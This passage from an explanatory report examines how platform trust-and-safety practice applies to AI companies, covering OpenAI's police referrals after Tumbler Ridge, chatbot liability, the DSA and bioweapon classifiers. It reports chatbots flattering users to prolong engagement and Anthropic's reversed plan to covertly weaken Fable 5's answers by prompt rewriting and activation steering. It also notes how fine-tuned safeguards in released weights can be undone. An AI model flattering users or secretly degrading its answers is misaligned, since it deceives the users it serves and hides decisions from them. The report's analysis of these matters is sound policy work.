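The more useful finding for investigators may be that familiar warning signs worked poorly. Analysts traditionally treat a wide range of techniques as a mark of a capable attacker. In this group, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and technical skill correlated only slightly more strongly. A model can supply skills that the user lacks. Anthropic's September report similarly concludes that a sophisticated attack no longer shows that a sophisticated group is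 behind it.

### Tumbler Ridge

Investigators of influence operations can take weeks to build a case. But when a user seems likely to hurt someone, reviewers have to decide quickly whether to call the police, often based on little more than a conversation.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for referral at the time. In February 2026 the person behind the account killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

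After the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for spotting banned users who came back had missed the killer. OpenAI reported the second account to the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out this sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, two days after a meeting with the government. By OpenAI's account, it had begun to revise its referral criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago", before the killings. The revised criteria allow for the possibility that a user who is about to commit violence never mentions a target, a means or a time to ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better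 detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. It later apologised for not having alerted the police.

Saying that new criteria would have caught a known killer is easier than predicting whom else they would catch, and the letter contains no estimate of how many other users would meet them. No one can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the killings eight months later.

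### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI published its first figure for referrals under the looser criteria on October 30, 2026, reporting "over 200" in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, objected that it gave no figure for an earlier quarter, without which nobody outside the company can tell whether referrals have gone up since Tumbler Ridge. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the announcement contained no breakdown. It would help to know how many accounts reviewers examined to make those referrals, and in how many cases the police found a real danger.

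Some of this may appear in a Community Safety Report that OpenAI has promised for 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026) says the report is due early that year, will cover the second half of 2026 and will address how well the company's safeguards work.

OpenAI also announced changes to ChatGPT's behavior. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, and it may end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence.

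The main objection to wider referral is privacy. People tell a chatbot things they would not post in public, including violent fantasies, intrusive thoughts and plots for novels. When a company volunteers such a conversation to the police, no judge has considered whether the evidence justifies the intrusion. A mistaken report could bring armed officers to the home of someone who is ill or was writing fiction. If users expect this, some of those who most need to talk may stop. O'Leary acknowledges the tension between privacy and public safety in the letter, and few people would want a company to keep quiet about a murder it had good reason to expect. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many harmless people a company would report for each dangerous one.

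### A hypothetical search for 100 plotters

In an invented example, a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. The company has a classifier that flags 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless users.

The classifier finds 99 of the 100 plotters. It also flags about 120,000 harmless users, or 0.01 percent of almost 1.2 billion. Although it classifies nearly everyone correctly, only about one flagged account in 1,200 belongs to a plotter, because harmless users vastly outnumber plotters.

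The company cannot send all these accounts to the police, so human reviewers have to find the 99 plotters. At ten minutes an account, this takes about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people. Mistakes are a bigger problem than time. If the reviewers judge 1 percent of the harmless accounts to be dangerous, they will report 1,200 innocent people along with at most 99 plotters. For at least half of their referrals to be correct, they can misjudge no more than one harmless account in 1,200.

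The company could raise the classifier's threshold to shorten the queue, but it would then miss more plotters. It could also tell reviewers to refer only users who mention a target, a means and a time. Few harmless people would mention all three, so the reviewers' task would be much easier, but they would miss a plotter who kept those details to himself. Under looser criteria, reviewers have to distinguish him from thousands of angry or distressed users using only the tone, persistence and other content of the conversations, because they cannot visit his home or ask his family whether he owns a gun.

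## Where platform experience fits generative AI poorly

Platform reviewers rarely had to judge a person from a private conversation alone. In 2025 and 2026, people in the trust and safety field debated this and other differences between platforms and AI services, and how much of what platforms had learned would still be useful at an AI company.

### Judging a post and composing an answer

A platform decides what to do with a finished post, but a chatbot's answer does not exist until the model writes it, so the developer has to decide what the model should say. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, argues that this is the better question and that platforms spent fifteen years on the wrong one. Generative AI also lacks the separate layers of hosting, ranking and recommending, because one model does all three jobs.

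A moderator reviewing a post that advises people to stop taking antidepressants immediately only has to decide whether it breaks a rule on medical misinformation. When someone tells a chatbot that they feel better and want to stop taking their antidepressants, the model has to choose how to respond. It could decline to discuss the matter, warn about withdrawal symptoms, explain how doctors reduce a dose, or ask how long the person has felt better. All of these answers could comply with the rules, but some are much more helpful than others.

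The essay therefore recommends that companies put most of their effort into training. Checks on the user's request should mainly help the model understand the context, and checks on the finished answer should be a last resort. The essay also endorses a proposal by Robbie Goldfarb, its author's colleague at Forum AI, to ask whether an answer falls within the range that qualified experts would consider reasonable. Goldfarb founded Forum AI with Campbell Brown, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). The company assesses models' answers against experts' criteria, so Goldfarb and the essay's author both have a commercial interest in this view.

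Much of the work still requires yes-or-no decisions, however. A classifier blocks a request or lets it through, and a company bans an account or leaves it open. Staff and anyone who reviews an appeal need clear rules for these decisions. The range of answers experts find reasonable also has limits, since someone must choose the experts and decide what to do when three of five find an answer reasonable. Carozza and Nossel expected AI companies' "paper-thin" policies to raise such questions of interpretation. Deciding what the model should say matters most in ordinary conversations, while enforcement against abuse still needs something like the platforms' rulebooks.

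### What a company can see

On a social network, other people reshare a post and anyone who sees it can report it. A chatbot conversation usually has one human participant. Someone who asks for help with a scam will not report the request, and the intended victim never sees the conversation. AI companies therefore lack resharing patterns and most of the user reports that platforms found so useful. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* concludes that AI companies depend far more than platforms do on the content itself.

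The essay acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic have found account-level behavioural signals. For example, Anthropic discovered that one Claude account was behind about 70 supposedly independent news sites. These signals work best against people who run many accounts or repeat themselves. A lone user thinking about violence may leave no such pattern, and in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI's reviewers had to judge what the user had written.

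Looking for patterns in accounts also requires a company to tell its users apart. It often can't when people use its model through a deployer, a business that builds a product on another company's model. For example, a tutoring service might send questions from 50,000 pupils to a developer's model through one account. The developer can scan the questions, but unless the service passes on an identifier for each pupil, it cannot tell whether ten alarming questions came from one child or from ten. It also may not know the pupils' ages or what the service does with the answers. If the developer bans the account, all 50,000 pupils lose access to the tutoring service.

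Some checks cover only the developer's own products. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company uses hash matching to detect child abuse images "on our first-party products". A deployer whose app accepts pictures cannot assume that Anthropic checks them the same way.

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot check that person's requests or ban them from using the model. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, and these may not last. Ravi Iyer told Frazier and colleagues that research suggests a capability suppressed by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) remains in the model and that other people can bring it back. Platforms have little experience with this problem because they nearly always run their own service.

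### Whose words they are

American law gives platforms wide protection from liability for what their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook. This protection let platforms develop their moderation without paying damages for every post they missed.

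A chatbot's developer will struggle to argue that the chatbot's words came from someone else, because it trained the model that wrote them. According to Carozza and Nossel, legal experts largely agree that language models will not have legal protection similar to that of online platforms.

The best-known case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had become intensely attached to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death. The defendants argued mainly that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment barred the claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Section 230 was not among the defences the judge listed.

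On May 21, 2025, Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida wrote in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". She was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and for that purpose she had to take Garcia's allegations as true. Some commentators have overstated her decision. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Judge* (2025), reported that she had found the outputs "are not protected speech", and the *Speed-Running* essay makes a similar claim.

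The defendants had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, since courts have protected speech in both settings. Conway replied that the comparison depended on how the chatbots resembled them. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue, and she found that the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. But she ruled that they could rely on their users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert its customers' rights.

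The company therefore lost the ruling but could still make its argument, and MLex reported that Conway told it to gather evidence on the point. The free-speech group FIRE argued in a brief that she had failed to appreciate what her decision meant for free speech. According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, the case settled in early 2026, leaving the question open. The essay adds that businesses may also be held responsible for the chatbots they deploy. Air Canada lost a case before a civil tribunal after it argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity".

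Greater liability may make some platform methods more valuable. Carozza and Nossel want AI companies to let people object to false or defamatory answers, receive a reply and, in cases of severe harm, reach a human. Platforms already have staff and procedures for such complaints. The remedy is harder for AI companies, because a platform can delete a libellous post, but a model may repeat the falsehood to the next person who asks. Carozza and Nossel think companies must prevent this repetition, which requires more than ruling on a single answer.

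### A law for platforms and search engines

Legislators have mostly written rules for search engines or for services where users share content with one another. David Sullivan, who directs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, told Frazier and colleagues that chatbots fall between the two. He doubts that the Kids Online Safety Act, a long-debated US bill, would have dealt with the problems children have had with chatbots even if Congress had passed it a year or two earlier.

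The EU's Digital Services Act also fits generative AI poorly. Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act, and its report for May to December 2025 covers moderation only for those aspects. The reported measures include action that Anthropic's outside search provider took against web addresses. Anthropic also says the Act's reporting templates are "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai.

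On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). By January 2027, OpenAI must meet extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being.

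The DSA designation may not cover everything ChatGPT does. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience and that the chat function does not always search the web. If a user asks how to vote by post, the new duties clearly apply when ChatGPT answers from web pages, but it is less certain that they apply when the model answers from what it learned in training. The Commission has left out a function before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging.

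But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as one. Even if it doesn't count, they expect the risk assessment to reveal something about the model, because its training also affects the search answers. Approved outside researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI, and others will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Most conversations are private, so the public data may reveal little about how people use ChatGPT.

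### Flattery, and whose job it is to notice

Content rules don't forbid flattery, so an AI company could enforce all of them and still miss the harm that worries Iyer most. He told Frazier and colleagues about a friend who asked a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas and was annoyed when it praised his question. Iyer thinks chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps them using the product, and he calls the belief that more use means more value the "original sin" of social media. Psychologists create closeness in a laboratory by telling people how much they like them and sharing stories about themselves, and Iyer says chatbots have learned to do both.

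Iyer thinks companies should help people finish what they came to do and then let them leave. He warned in October 2025 that a business model that depends on longer use, such as advertising, would push companies towards harmful design. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI has since announced that it will extend advertising in ChatGPT across Europe.

The pursuit of engagement may not be the only cause. Iyer also mentions that developers train models on the answers people say they prefer, and people tend to like praise. A model could therefore learn to flatter even if nobody at the company wanted to prolong the conversation, and changing the business model would then not be enough. The size of the problem is also unclear. Frazier cited OpenAI's finding that companionship and similar uses made up 1.9 percent of ChatGPT use, and Iyer replied that 1.9 percent of 700 million users is a lot of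 people. But the figure is a share of uses, so it doesn't show how many users are involved, and it may miss cases like that of Iyer's friend, who was not looking for a companion.

Frazier doubts that lawmakers should decide how agreeable a chatbot may be, since sometimes a person just wants to hear that their sister is being mean. Sullivan worries that a law would turn Iyer's concerns into a fixed checklist, so that a company could remove one notorious feature and declare its product safe. Iyer answers that some harmful patterns are already well known, and he thinks the case for limits is much stronger for children. AI companies can also retrain their models to behave differently, which platforms cannot do with their users.

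Sullivan blames the way companies divide the work. He says one team studies catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, a responsible AI team with roots in the study of automated decisions looks at bias and accountability, and trust and safety staff make up a third team. He thinks these teams talk to each other too little, and that some AI companies neglect monitoring because they expect to get the model right from the start. He would also like more focus on products and less on models, since people encounter the technology through products.

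When teams are divided this way, flattery could easily be nobody's responsibility, because it is not a catastrophe and is usually not discrimination or a breach of the usage policy. But Sullivan gives no evidence of how common this division is. Anthropic's vacancy for a chemical weapons specialist combined reviewing traffic for violations with testing what the model can do, so at least some jobs cover both kinds of work.

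### When one miss is too many

Platforms accept that they will always miss some violations, and judge themselves by how many they miss. This works for spam, where missing 1 percent means that people see a little of it. But if an AI company misses 1 percent of the people who want help with a biological weapon, one of them might kill thousands.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic believes its safeguards make the risk of catastrophe from such weapons "low but still not negligible". These safeguards include classifiers that check conversations in real time, rewards for people who find weaknesses, threat intelligence and protection against theft of the weights.

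Several safeguards together can miss far fewer dangerous requests than any one of them alone. If three classifiers each miss one in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But a disguise that works against one classifier may well work against the others. In the worst case, all three miss the same requests, and one in ten still gets through.

Platforms have some experience with harms that, unlike spam, they will not tolerate at any level. For child abuse images, they built hash matching to find every known copy. An AI company can also withhold a dangerous ability altogether. When Fable 5's classifiers detect certain requests about advanced biology, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic plans to let vetted researchers use Mythos 5 for such work. Anthropic says it prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage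 over precision to release the model sooner, so some harmless requests will also go to the older model, which is easier to justify when the risk is biological weapons rather than rude comments.

Even so, Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Preventing this is a job for computer security staff, and experience with content moderation is of little help to them.

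### The case that platform lessons transfer

Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok and was a director of trust and safety at the games company Rockstar, makes the strongest case for using platform experience. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), she draws five lessons from the public backlash against technology companies in the late 2010s. She accepts, however, that AI harms differ in kind. Social media mostly amplified what users wrote, while AI systems generate content, make decisions and act.

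Her first lesson is that safety is a social problem as well as a technical one. Early moderation teams often did not understand local cultures, so they removed harmless posts and left harmful ones up. She wants child development specialists to help design AI products for minors and have a say in decisions, instead of testing the products at the end. Her second lesson is to build safety in from the start. Before development begins, a company should ask what could go wrong and who would suffer, and write the answers into the product's requirements.

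The third lesson is to be open about test results, failures and incidents, because trust is hard to win back. The fourth is to prepare for harms that nobody foresaw, by watching for new patterns and sharing findings with other companies. Platforms were slow to do this and hosted Islamic State material for years before they set up a shared database of hashes. Finally, she thinks companies should involve the people most at risk from a product in designing it and pay them for their expertise.

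These lessons concern how a company organises its work, so they apply whether it judges posts or trains a model. Vykhrest supports them with examples and experience rather than measurements, and gives no figures for her claim that adding safety later is "exponentially costlier". The lessons also address some differences between platforms and generative AI better than others. A child psychologist on the design team might notice that a chatbot flatters teenagers long before anyone writes a rule about it. But consultation can't show a developer what people do with downloaded weights, and learning from incidents is a poor plan if the first one could be a catastrophe.

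### A hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 tested the lesson about openness. The model had a safeguard against people who might use it to develop rival frontier models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fable 5 silently passed requests that triggered the safeguard to a less capable model. But the original system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), stated that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model" and that the safeguard would not be visible to the user.

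Anthropic instead planned to make Fable 5's own answers less effective. The methods it named were changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it generated a response, and adding a small set of specially trained weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

Some platforms have shown a post to fewer people without telling its author, who still sees the post in its usual place and may blame the topic for the lack of response. A researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer from an AI model can be worse off than that author, because the answer itself is poorer and the researcher may build on it. Neither can appeal, because neither knows that a decision was made.

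Platforms would also recognize Anthropic's reason for secrecy, since they have long been reluctant to show abusers how detection works. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly with few false alarms.

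After an outcry from AI researchers, Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". In its apps, Opus 4.8 now answers the flagged requests and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model receive a reason for the refusal. Critics disagreed about whether this was enough. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction itself, while the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the restriction legitimate and the secrecy a serious mistake.

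Vykhrest had warned that companies either disclose their problems or see them leak, and had praised Anthropic for publishing model cards. Anthropic did voluntarily disclose this practice in such a document, but it was 319 pages long, and users would not have been told when the safeguard affected them. Her argument for disclosure therefore needs to cover individual decisions as well as general practices. Openness may also have a drawback, because if Anthropic is right that it could aim the hidden safeguard more precisely, the visible one will interrupt more people who were doing nothing wrong, at least until Anthropic improves it.
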